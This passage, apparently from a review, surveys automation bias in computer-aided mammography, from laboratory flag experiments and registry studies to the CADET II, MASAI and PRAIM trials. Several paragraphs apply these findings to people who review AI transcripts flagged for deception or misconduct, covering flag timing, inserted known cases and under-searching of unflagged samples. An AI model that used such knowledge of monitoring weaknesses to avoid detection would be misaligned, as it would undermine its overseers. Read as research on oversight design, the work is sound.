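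Moher and colleagues tested whether trust matters by varying only how reliable the marks were. Their 163 participants looked for a T among Ls on a cloudy background that resembled breast tissue, and a third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no marks. In the other two groups, a red ring appeared on every display with a T and on half of those without. When there was a T, the ring surrounded it 75% of the time in one group and 25% of the time in the other. Nobody told the participants how accurate the rings were.

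| | No rings | Rings usually wrong | Rings usually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, overall | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Targets found, ring on the target | – | 84% | 89% |
| Targets found, ring on another item | – | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer "absent" correctly, ring present | – | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Time to answer "absent" correctly, no ring | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

Reliable rings helped overall, but when they were in the wrong place, people found only 42% of targets, compared with 63% without rings. Misplaced rings did not cause this loss in the group whose rings were unreliable. The rings looked the same in both groups, so captured attention alone cannot explain the loss. People with unreliable rings still used them, finding ringed targets more often and faster than people without rings, but they kept searching when the ringed item turned out to be an L rather than a target.

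The times also suggest that trust in the rings made people search less in general. When the rings were reliable, people gave up about 0.8 seconds sooner even on displays without a ring. A ring on the display shortened the search by only another quarter of a second.

Some of this early stopping was reasonable. Once someone had checked a ringed item and found an L, the chance of a target elsewhere was 20% with reliable rings and 43% with unreliable ones. Out of every 300 displays, 100 had a ring but no target, and another 25 with reliable rings, or 75 with unreliable ones, had a target outside the ring. Participants with reliable rings therefore had less to gain from searching on, although if the target were a cancer, finding it could still be worth the extra second or two.

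Captured attention may still matter in other settings. In an earlier experiment by Moher, a conspicuous item that was never the target also made people stop sooner and miss more. Moher and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on whether people had a reason to look at the item. Starting with the ring was sensible even when it was usually wrong, but people had no reason to start with the irrelevant item.

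### Messages instead of marks

A written message beside the image can influence a reader without drawing their eyes to a particular spot. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports four experiments with such messages, involving 152 lay people. Each person read 300 mammograms. The computer flagged 20 of the 30 with a tumour and 90 of the 270 without one. In two experiments the flag read "Cancer Present", and in the other two "Cancer Likely". For each wording, one experiment left unflagged images without a message, and the other labelled them "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" to match.

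The effect persisted when messages replaced the marks. Overall, people missed more tumours when the computer had not flagged them and raised more false alarms when it had flagged a healthy image. The difference in misses between flagged and unflagged tumours was larger when the wording was "present" rather than "likely", and when every image carried a message. People also missed more tumours in total when every image carried a message, perhaps because an explicit "absent" encouraged them to stop looking.

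People missed the fewest tumours when a definite message appeared only on suspicious images, so Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that version in clinics. The four versions did not differ significantly in false alarms, in the share of images that people called suspicious, or in the precision of those calls. The case for definite wording is fairly weak because the comparison includes an odd result. When "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspicious images, people missed *more* flagged tumours than unflagged ones. The researchers could not explain this, and it did not happen when unflagged images were labelled "Cancer Not Likely". "Cancer Present" was also wrong on 90 of the 110 images that carried it, and professionals might soon stop believing such a message.

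The messages mainly shifted people's cutoffs. Averaged over the four experiments, d′ was not significantly different for flagged and unflagged images, but people demanded much less evidence for flagged ones. By the formula in the section on arithmetic, a rational reader with a d′ of 2 should have shifted her cutoff by about 0.7 standard deviations in these experiments, and she would also have missed more unflagged tumours than flagged ones. So the difference in misses, which Patterson and Kunar call over-reliance, shows that people used the messages, but not that they used them too much. To show harm, the researchers would have needed a group that saw no messages.

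These experiments probably resemble reviewing an AI transcript labelled "deception" more closely than the red-box experiments do. They suggest that such a label could change how much evidence a reviewer requires, even if it highlights no passage. But the participants searched single images, whereas a reviewer can spend minutes rereading a transcript.

Flags can also affect how people judge what they have already found. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, asked participants who reported a mass whether it was cancerous or benign. Participants more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when a box marked a different spot. Reduced search cannot easily explain this error, because they had already reported a mass. The error resembles the suspicion that radiologists dismiss ambiguous findings because they carry no mark. However,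 Kunar and Watson note that the effect did not appear in all of their laboratory's experiments.

### Reading first, or asking for the flags

Kunar tested whether people use flags better if they look at the image first. Participants read 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 10% of which contained a tumour. In one experiment, the flags, shown as boxes, either appeared with the image or stayed hidden until the participant had answered and chosen to see them. With automatic flags, participants missed 26% of tumours and raised false alarms on 30% of healthy images. With optional flags, they missed 32% and raised false alarms on 17%.

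People asked for the boxes on only 34% of images, and did not ask significantly more often when there was a tumour, so they were poor at knowing when they needed help. False boxes misled them more often when they had asked for the boxes than when the boxes appeared automatically. The drop in false alarms therefore seems to come from seeing fewer false boxes rather than judging them better.

In an experiment mentioned earlier, radiologists did better with marks shown on request than with marks that were always visible. Kunar points out that cancers were common in that experiment and some of the images were repeated. Drew and colleagues also found that on-request marks did not make people miss more unmarked targets, even rare ones. But they compared these marks with no marks, and they awarded points for good performance, which may have encouraged people to use the marks.

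In Kunar's other experiment, participants first answered without the boxes, then always saw them and answered again. They missed 21% of tumours, compared with 29% when boxes appeared from the start, and false alarms did not differ significantly. The improvement came from tumours where the box was in the wrong place. A simple explanation is that participants found these tumours in the first look, before a box could draw their attention away. Because the second look lasted only about half a second, Kunar instead suggests that people trusted the box to have found something they had missed. But that trust should also have led to more false alarms on healthy images with a box, and it didn't.

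When people read the images first, they missed 11% of correctly marked tumours instead of 6%, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer and dismissed correct boxes more readily. Overall d′ did not improve, which is hard to reconcile with fewer misses and unchanged false alarms, so the benefit needs replication. People may also search less carefully if they know that a second look with marks will follow. Kunar cites eye-tracking evidence for this from Du-Crow and colleagues, though any such effect did not prevent the overall drop in misses here.

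The Milan radiologists gained almost nothing from deciding before they saw the AI's advice. That advice assessed the whole case, whereas Kunar's boxes marked specific locations. Perhaps an unaided first reading protects a reader's search from the AI's influence more than it protects their judgement. If so, it would help people reviewing an AI most when the tool highlights passages in a long transcript, and less when it only gives a verdict.

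### Warnings, confidence scores and inserted targets

Warning people about the flags' mistakes helps only a little. Kunar and Watson first told one group that the boxes greatly help people find cancers and another that the boxes could cause people to miss them, and found no difference between the groups. They then told one group to use the boxes and the other to ignore them because they were often incorrect. When half the images had a tumour, the group told to ignore the boxes raised fewer false alarms on falsely marked images and missed fewer tumours that lay outside the box. When 10% of the images had a tumour, that group raised fewer false alarms but did not miss fewer tumours.

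People told to ignore the boxes still made more errors when the boxes were wrong, which suggests that the boxes drew some of their attention involuntarily. Each experiment compared a warning with praise and had no neutral group, so praise may account for part of the difference by making the group that received it rely on the boxes more. If an instruction to ignore a flag worked completely, the flag would serve no purpose.

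In experiments on clusters of calcifications, people could request marks that came with confidence values, which might help them decide which flags deserved attention. They acted more often on marks with higher values, and this tendency was stronger for correct marks than for false ones, but their sensitivity and specificity were no better than without marks. Adding a score for the whole image made people spend longer on high-scoring images, but they also raised more false alarms on those images when no mark was available.

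To counter the prevalence effect, airport screening systems can insert pictures of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tell the screener whether she caught them. In letter-search experiments, adding known targets with feedback made people miss fewer rare targets. But when people searched for two different letters, the benefit for each depended on how often that letter had been inserted. Inserting examples of one kind of threat may therefore do little to help people find another.

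A developer could insert transcripts with known misconduct into the reviewers' queue. In the earlier example, 57 of 20,055 flagged transcripts were harmful. Adding about 350 known cases would raise the prevalence from 0.3% to 2% and increase the reading by less than 2%. The developer could also measure how many of the known cases reviewers miss, which isn't possible in ordinary review. The results with letters make it doubtful that the added cases would help reviewers catch unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

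### Where lay people and radiologists differ

Lay people and radiologists both miss more cancers when marks are absent or in the wrong place. The inserted cancers in Evans's study suggest that rarity also affects both groups. The groups differ more in how they respond to false marks. These often raised lay people's false alarms, but they did not lead experienced breast readers to recall more healthy women in the experiments by Alberdi and Taib and their colleagues. Like lay people, inexperienced readers of brain scans often followed false flags.

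The main difficulty with the simplified images was also finding the tumour, because the experimenters made sure that people could recognise it once they looked at it. Radiologists often have to decide whether a spot they have found is cancer. These experiments therefore probably make incomplete search seem more important than it is in practice, and are less useful for explaining why an expert looks at a cancer and dismisses it.

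Participants also had little reason to be careful. In the experiment with optional boxes, Kunar excluded one person who had answered most images in under a fifth of a second, then discarded 14% of the remaining responses as too fast or too slow. In the next experiment she encouraged people to take their time, but their first look still averaged 1.25 seconds. These effect sizes are therefore poor estimates for professionals, even where the effects go in the same direction.

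## Observational studies of computer-aided detection in routine practice

In routine practice, radiologists read the images of real patients, cancers occur at their natural rate, and mistakes have consequences. American cancer registries record which women were diagnosed with cancer after their mammogram, so researchers can count the cancers that radiologists missed as well as those they found. But in the studies described here, researchers did not assign CAD at random, so comparing mammograms read with and without it also means comparing different clinics, years and patients.

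### Approval, payment and spread

FDA approval alone did little to spread the software. In 2001, three years after approval, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Congress then required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover CAD, and Medicare raised its payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2016, more than 92% of American imaging facilities had it, according to UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit*.

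Money was not the only reason for using CAD. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, quotes an editorial by Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center that gives several others. Manufacturers built CAD into digital mammography machines, radiologists found its marks reassuring, and a radiologist accused of missing a cancer might argue that the software had not marked it either. These reasons could apply even if CAD did not help radiologists find more cancers.

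Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost over $400 million a year, with Medicare paying about $7 per examination and many private insurers paying more than $20. Medicare stopped paying for CAD in 2018, according to UCLA Health.

### Looking again after the marks

In 2001, Freer and Ulissey published an early clinical study that seemed to justify the expense of computer-aided detection. At a community breast centre that screened 12,860 women, the radiologist recorded a decision about each woman unaided, then turned on the computer's marks and decided again. The second look raised the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7% and the number of cancers detected from 41 to 49, an increase of 19.5%. CancerNetwork reported that Freer told a conference no other new method had improved his centre's detection rate so much at one time.

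The additional recalls also found cancer about as often as the others. Of the roughly 150 additional women who came back for tests, 8 had cancer, or one in 19, compared with one in 20 among the women recalled before the marks appeared.

Eight cancers are too few for a precise estimate, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between about 8% and 38%. The design also favours the software, because it credits the marks with every cancer found on the second look, although a radiologist who looks twice might find some of these without any marks. The design is also unlikely to reveal harm. The radiologist records her unaided findings before she sees the marks, so a missing mark can't stop her from noticing something. If she searches less carefully the first time because she expects help, that loss doesn't show up either, because there is no comparison group of women whose radiologists worked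 entirely without CAD.

### Before and after installation

Comparing a clinic's results before and after it installs CAD avoids these problems. Lehman and colleagues cite comparisons of this kind, including a 2004 study of an academic practice. The practice's 24 radiologists read 56,432 mammograms without the software and 59,139 with it. They recalled 11.4% of women in both periods, and found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 examinations without CAD and 3.55 with it.

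The 95% confidence interval for the change in detection runs from 11% fewer cancers to 19% more, so this result does not clearly contradict the earlier one. Even 115,571 mammograms were too few to exclude a benefit almost as large as the one in Texas.

The detection rate can also fail to show a real benefit. If CAD helps radiologists find some cancers a year earlier, the detection rate will rise in the first year, then fall back towards its old level because those cancers will be missing from the next year's total. The lasting signs of a benefit would be smaller tumours at diagnosis and fewer interval cancers. Studies of routine practice therefore need to follow women after screening and record how advanced their cancers were.

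Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led three studies that did some or all of this. Yee, in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, calls him one of CAD's most prominent sceptics. His team's first study, published in 2007, covered 43 facilities in three states, and seven of the facilities installed CAD between 1998 and 2002. The second, in 2011, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 facilities, of which 25 installed it. The table shows results at the facilities that installed CAD. It lists ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) separately. In DCIS, abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, and many cases never become dangerous.

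| | 2007 study, before | After | 2011 study, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, including DCIS | 4.15 | 4.20 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the 2007 study, sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%. The increase could easily be due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with the software. Fenton's team estimated that finding one additional cancer with CAD took 157 additional recalls and 15 biopsies. In Texas it had taken 19 recalls. In an accompanying editorial, the radiologist Ferris Hall called the results "a substantial hit to this technology", MDedge reported.

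The radiologists seem to have become more willing to recall women while remaining about as good at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In the bell-curve model from the section on arithmetic, their d′ was 2.15 before installation and 2.13 afterwards. Fenton's team also reported a lower AUROC with the software, at 0.871 compared with 0.919. But that analysis included the 36 facilities that never installed CAD, so the gap may partly reflect differences between facilities.

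In the larger 2011 study, specificity fell by only half a percentage point instead of three, and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician. The number of cancers found fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per 1,000, but the software probably did not cause this, since finding fewer cancers at the same sensitivity implies that there were fewer to find. However, there is no sign that cancers were diagnosed earlier. The average invasive tumour measured 18.6 mm before installation and 19.4 mm after, and the share at the earliest invasive stage went from 60% to 58%, as Yee reports. If the software had a benefit that the detection rate did not show, the average tumour should have become smaller and the early-stage share larger.

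Fenton's third study, *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection*, did find a sign of earlier diagnosis in 409,459 mammograms of 163,099 Medicare patients aged 67 to 89. Health Imaging reported that women screened with CAD had more diagnoses of DCIS, more follow-up tests, and invasive cancers at an earlier stage. But if the software leads radiologists to find additional slow-growing tumours, the average stage improves even when they find no dangerous cancer sooner. Fenton told The ASCO Post that DCIS progresses "slowly, if at all", and his team warned that many cases in older women may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm.

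The increase in DCIS probably occurred because DCIS often appears as calcifications, which the software marked more reliably than masses in Burhenne's collection. Radiologists who follow such marks will find more of what the software detects easily, whether or not those findings are the most important. Reviewers of language models could likewise find more trivial untruths if a probe detected those more reliably than serious deception, but nobody has tested this with reviewers.

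### The largest comparison

Lehman and colleagues combined data from five American registries for 2003 to 2009. In these data, 271 radiologists read 495,818 digital mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if the radiologist read the mammogram as normal and the woman received a cancer diagnosis within a year, or before her next screening if that came sooner. The last two rows of the table cover the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD.

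| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, including DCIS | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity, same 107 radiologists | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, same 107 radiologists | 90.7% | 89.6% |

For all radiologists, the only clear difference in these rows is the higher rate of DCIS with CAD. The other differences are small enough to be due to chance.

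A study can find no benefit because it is too small to detect one, as with the academic practice, but this one is large enough to be informative. After adjusting for differences between the women, the researchers estimated that the odds of catching a cancer with CAD were 0.81 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.10). The upper end of that interval corresponds to a sensitivity of about 88.3%, one percentage point higher than without CAD. Burhenne's figures implied a gain of 16 points, or about 5 after allowing for the correct marks that radiologists ignore. Unless the comparison is badly biased, both predictions were too high.

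The result for the 107 radiologists is more alarming. They caught 83.3% of cancers with the software (odds of 5 to 1) and 89.6% without it (odds of 8.6 to 1). The odds ratio is 0.58, or 0.53 after adjustment for differences between the women. The researchers note that radiologists in experiments overlooked cancers that CAD had left unmarked, which could explain the result. They also advise caution, because this is a subgroup result and the confidence interval for the adjusted ratio (0.29 to 0.97) almost includes 1, which would mean no effect.

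That caution seems right. These radiologists used the software for most of their work and read only 45,990 mammograms without it. At the usual rate of cancer, about 225 of those would have come from women with the disease, so the difference between 83.3% and 89.6% amounts to about 14 cancers. The evidence that CAD didn't help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

### Other differences between the women

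The obvious objection to all these studies is confounding, where something other than the software differs between the groups and also affects the outcome, so its effect looks like an effect of the software.

Differences in the time since a woman's last mammogram can distort comparisons of screening with and without CAD. Cancers are harder to see in women screened every year because the tumours have had less time to grow. In Fenton's 2007 data, radiologists caught 77% of cancers in women last screened about a year earlier and 88% in women last screened about two years earlier. In the data from Lehman and colleagues, 73% of the women screened with CAD had last had a mammogram about a year before, compared with 58% of those screened without it. Based on Fenton's figures, this imbalance alone would make the share of cancers caught 1.7 percentage points lower with CAD, which is nearly all of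 the 2-point difference between the groups.

But Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this factor, as well as for age, ethnicity, year and registry, and the difference did not shrink. The odds ratio is 0.84 from the raw percentages and 0.81 after adjustment.

Researchers can adjust only for recorded differences between patients and examinations. Breast density, which makes cancers harder to see, was missing for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD and 14% of those read with it. Clinics may also have used CAD more for difficult cases. Non-Hispanic white women made up 83% of examinations with CAD and 49% of those without, and 2 Minute Medicine notes that such imbalances may indicate other, unmeasured differences. Comparing the same 107 radiologists with and without CAD removes differences in skill, but some of them used CAD at one site and not at another, and the patients at those sites may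 have differed.

If CAD truly raised sensitivity by 5 points, unrecorded factors would have to lower sensitivity in the CAD group by 7 points to produce the measured difference of minus 2. That is about four times the effect of the imbalance in screening intervals, so a large hidden benefit is unlikely. A small benefit or a small harm is harder to rule out.

### Misuse and outdated software

Some radiologists also defended CAD by arguing that misuse was driving up recalls, as Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008) reports. A busy radiologist can turn on the marks before finishing the unaided reading that the instructions require, or dismiss a doubtful finding because CAD did not mark it. The registry studies could not check for this, because Fenton's 2007 study recorded only whether a facility was using CAD in a given month, and Lehman and colleagues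 knew which mammograms radiologists had read with CAD but not how they had used it. Fenton accepted that misuse might explain why his results differed from those of the small favourable studies, and told Yee that doctors may not be using the software effectively in daily practice.

This explanation is plausible, since radiologists in the experiment by Ciatto and colleagues apparently dropped unmarked findings even while researchers were watching. But it's a weak defence of CAD, because insurers paid for the tool as radiologists actually used it, and women received the resulting care. If a tool helps only when tired people resist an obvious shortcut, it will often fail to help. A company that wants the people reviewing its AI to form independent opinions would probably do better to hide each flag until they have entered their own opinion than to rely on an instruction, although the experiments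 on reading first had mixed results.

The defenders' best evidence came from Matthew Gromet of Charlotte Radiology, who evaluated nearly a quarter of a million mammograms. Diagnostic Imaging reports that single reading with CAD was more sensitive than double reading and led to fewer recalls. It was also more sensitive than single reading without CAD, but led to more recalls. Lehman and colleagues class this study with those that use historical controls, which compare results with those from an earlier period. The objection about confounding that defenders raise against the unfavourable studies therefore applies to this one too.

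Defenders could also say that the software had improved. All seven facilities that installed CAD in Fenton's 2007 study used the same product, in versions from 2002 or earlier, and the mammograms came from the first months or years of use. Lehman and colleagues partly answered this objection by studying digital mammograms up to 2009. Excluding each radiologist's first year of using CAD did not change their results. But they did not record each clinic's product or version. None of these studies covers the deep-learning systems that researchers later tested in randomised trials.

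### Why earlier tests had looked better

CAD's early reputation rested largely on tests of the software alone and on clinical studies in which radiologists read each image first without CAD and then with it. Neither kind of study covers the ways CAD can fail in practice. Tests of the software don't measure how radiologists respond to its marks, and the second-look studies make radiologists use CAD exactly as its designers intended.

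Experiments that compared the same radiologists with and without CAD were better at predicting its effect in practice. Neither the large British experiment nor the American one by Cole and colleagues found a significant benefit on average, which is close to what the registries showed. Some laboratory experiments could therefore predict performance in practice, and buyers had more reason to trust the ones that had measured people's decisions.

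Experiments can make computer-aided detection look more useful than it is in a clinic. Case sets enriched with cancers make radiologists more ready to suspect cancer, and a needless recall in an experiment frightens no patient. A radiologist who acted on the software's marks as readily in a clinic would soon exceed the recall rates that her profession considers acceptable.

*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared radiologists' performance in the clinic and in the laboratory. In the laboratory, nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. On average they performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another. Laboratory experiments could therefore exaggerate the benefit of an aid that catches errors, because readers who make more errors give it more to correct. The size of the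 difference between the two settings is uncertain. For example, if the researchers selected cancers that clinic readers had detected, that alone would make the clinic results look better.

The biggest difference may be what people learn over months of use. Lehman and colleagues calculate that if CAD increased detection by 20%, the most optimistic claim, it would make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer found. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year would therefore see about two marks a year that could save her from a mistake, among 4,000 to 8,000 false ones. If she dismisses one of the two, she may not find out until the woman returns with a larger tumour, if she finds out at all.

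Under these conditions, radiologists learn from experience to dismiss marks, and the registry data are consistent with this. Recalls rose noticeably at the early facilities in Fenton's 2007 study, rose less in the 2011 study, and were no more common with CAD in the data from Lehman and colleagues. The apparent trend could have other causes, because the studies covered different clinics. In a later British trial, radiologists using CAD recalled 160 of 201 women with cancer. CAD had correctly marked the cancer in 16 of the 41 women they did not recall, and a review found no obvious pattern in which marks the radiologists had ignored, according to AuntMinnie.

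### Performance when the aid is gone

Long use of an aid might also weaken people's own skill, which would matter whenever the aid is unavailable or misses something, but there is no sign of this in the mammography data. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD used it for most of them, and their sensitivity without it was 89.6%, slightly above the overall figure for mammograms read without CAD.

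A 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, is more worrying. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the live video, and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done *without* AI by 19 experienced doctors in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

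This may not be a loss of skill. Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so the later group may have been healthier. The workload also grew, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI, and hurried doctors find less. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before it arrived, so if the AI helped at all, something else must have lowered detection in the second period. And if the doctors did perform worse on days without AI, they may just have been less attentive without the boxes on the screen, which is easier to reverse than lost skill.

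For AI oversight, the main concern would be reviewers who normally work with flags but also read random samples of unflagged transcripts. If they search those samples less thoroughly than someone who has never had flags, a developer will underestimate how much its detector misses. This inference from medicine is weak, given the problems with the Polish study.

### Paying for results

CAD spread across the United States before anyone had shown that it improved screening. Once clinics owned the software and insurers paid for it, unfavourable studies took years to have any effect. Elmore and Lee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, argue that medicine is about to repeat this mistake with newer AI. AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* summarises the changes they propose.

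Elmore and Lee's main proposal is that insurers should pay for AI when it improves patients' outcomes, not merely when it performs well in an artificial test. For mammography, that would mean finding more of the invasive cancers that are likely to kill and having fewer interval cancers. An increase in DCIS would not count as success. Because such outcomes take years to measure, they suggest that insurers pay provisionally, require the makers to collect evidence, and review the results at intervals.

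Before clinics adopt the software widely, Elmore and Lee also want researchers to study how and when it should show its output. They expect automation bias to be most harmful when radiologists see the output before forming their own opinion. In the Milan experiment, however, deciding first gave almost no protection against wrong advice, which suggests that this expectation needs testing for each tool. Elmore and Lee also call for clearer legal responsibility when a doctor and a program together miss a cancer. This matters because, as Berry's point about malpractice suits shows, a radiologist may want the marks for legal protection even if they don't help her patients.

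Their demand for continued evaluation after approval is the hardest to meet. UW Medicine points out that an algorithm may be out of date by the time a five-year study of it ends. Elmore and Lee therefore propose that researchers keep collecting new images from representative patients to test each new version on current cases. These tests would quickly show whether an update had made the software itself worse, but measuring how radiologists respond to the update would still require a study that includes radiologists.

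## Randomised trials of older software and newer AI

Clinics that used CAD may have differed from other clinics in ways the registries did not record. Randomisation solves this problem because chance decides how radiologists read each woman's mammogram. A large English trial tested the older software this way, and a Swedish trial tested deep learning.

### One reader with CAD against two readers

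Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen led the English trial, CADET II, and her team published the main result in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). Two people normally read each mammogram in Britain, but readers were scarce, so the trial tested whether one reader with CAD could find as many cancers as two without it.

The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Nearly all the women were in the third group, so the main comparison is between two ways of reading the same mammograms. This is more precise than comparing separate groups of women, because both methods have the same cancers to find. The two small groups may have been included so that no reader could count on someone else to catch her mistakes.

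The third group had 227 cancers among 28,204 women whose results the researchers could evaluate, according to NEJM Clinician. Double reading found 199 of the cancers and single reading with CAD found 198. Both methods found the same 170, and each found nearly 30 that the other missed. Single reading with CAD recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for double reading, or about 140 more women without finding more cancers. The trial's sensitivities of about 87% leave out cancers that both methods missed, so they are higher than they would be if interval cancers were included.

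AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) contrasts the CADET II result with Fenton's unfavourable 2007 result. Much of the contrast comes from differences in what the studies compared. Fenton and Lehman compared American radiologists, who usually read alone, with and without CAD. CADET II had no group with a single unaided reader, so it doesn't directly show what CAD added.

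Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology: Mammo CAD, double reading each have advantages* reports that a second reader usually adds 4 to 13% more cancers. As a rough estimate, then, one unaided reader would have found 176 to 191 of the cancers, and CAD would have contributed the other 7 to 22. But chance could have shifted the difference between the two methods by about 15 cancers either way. If a second reader added less than about 8% at these centres, CAD may have contributed nothing, and the trial's result would be consistent with the registries.

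Training may also have helped. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011) report in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* that staff needed four days of training, including two spent practising on old films as if they were screening. The registries covered radiologists in ordinary clinics, regardless of how much training they had.

Guerriero and colleagues also calculated that dropping the second reader saved £1,176 per 1,000 women, but the five additional recalls cost £764. With equipment, maintenance and training included, CAD cost £227 more than double reading per 1,000 women in large screening units and £590 more in small ones. The British programme had not adopted it by 2011.

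### Sorting mammograms by risk in Sweden

The Swedish trial, MASAI, gave the software a larger role. It randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The AI gave each mammogram in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored below 10, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

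The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologists turned them on at the end of their reading. Hernström and colleagues showed the score early, in effect trying to use the prevalence effect seen in the laboratory. They hoped that radiologists who knew how likely cancer was would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

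Another label identified the most suspicious 1.2%. The radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and all but two had been reading them for more than five years.

The table combines these results with the later follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026).

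| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, not yet invasive | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

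Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9 to 51%). The group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, or about one additional recall per additional cancer. The early Texas study had 19 additional recalls per additional cancer, and Fenton's first study had 157.

Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read, so they knew when they were reading the AI group and might have read more carefully. Practice may also have contributed to the increase in detection. The increase was only 20% in the first 80,000 women, so it must have been more than 50% among the rest. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists came to trust the AI as they learned what had happened to the women they recalled. But the later figure is based on fewer than 200 cancers and could also be due to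 chance.

### Fewer interval cancers, or just no more

Because a higher detection rate may partly reflect overdiagnosis, MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers tested for non-inferiority, meaning whether AI-supported reading was at most slightly worse than the old method. They decided in advance to accept it if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of 20% or more.

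The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. MASAI narrowly passed its test but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Passing is still a good result for a method that removes nearly half the readings. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer larger than 2 cm (38 compared with 48), but these differences could be due to chance.

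The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Little comes from the 11 fewer interval cancers, since the published rates correspond to about 82 with AI and 93 without. Doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in total in the AI group, although randomisation should have made the two groups equally prone to the disease.

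Some of those 65 are probably cancers that double reading would have found at the next screening, and those women benefit from earlier treatment. Others may be overdiagnosed. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring about overdiagnosis, since 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive and both groups had the same number of low-grade DCIS cases. The next screening round should provide more evidence.

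In the experiments with wrong advice, radiologists' sensitivity dropped sharply on cancers the software had missed. MASAI is consistent with this, because such cancers may be too few to affect the total much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* tested the version used in MASAI on Norwegian data, where 87.1% of the cancers found at screening scored 10. If the same held in Sweden, about 34 of the 262 cancers that double reading found would have scored lower. If sensitivity on those fell by 32 percentage points, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, radiologists would miss about 11 more of them.

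Invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, may be an example. Radiologists found 31 of them with AI and 40 without, although they found more of the most common invasive type with AI. But the difference in lobular cancers could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite earlier research that does not support the idea that AI gives these cancers low scores.

### Alerts after a normal reading in Germany

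The largest recent study, PRAIM, was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites, where two radiologists read every mammogram. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. It tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal and set an alert on the most suspicious 1.5%. A radiologist first read a mammogram with an alert without seeing any marks. If she called it normal, the alert appeared, outlined the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

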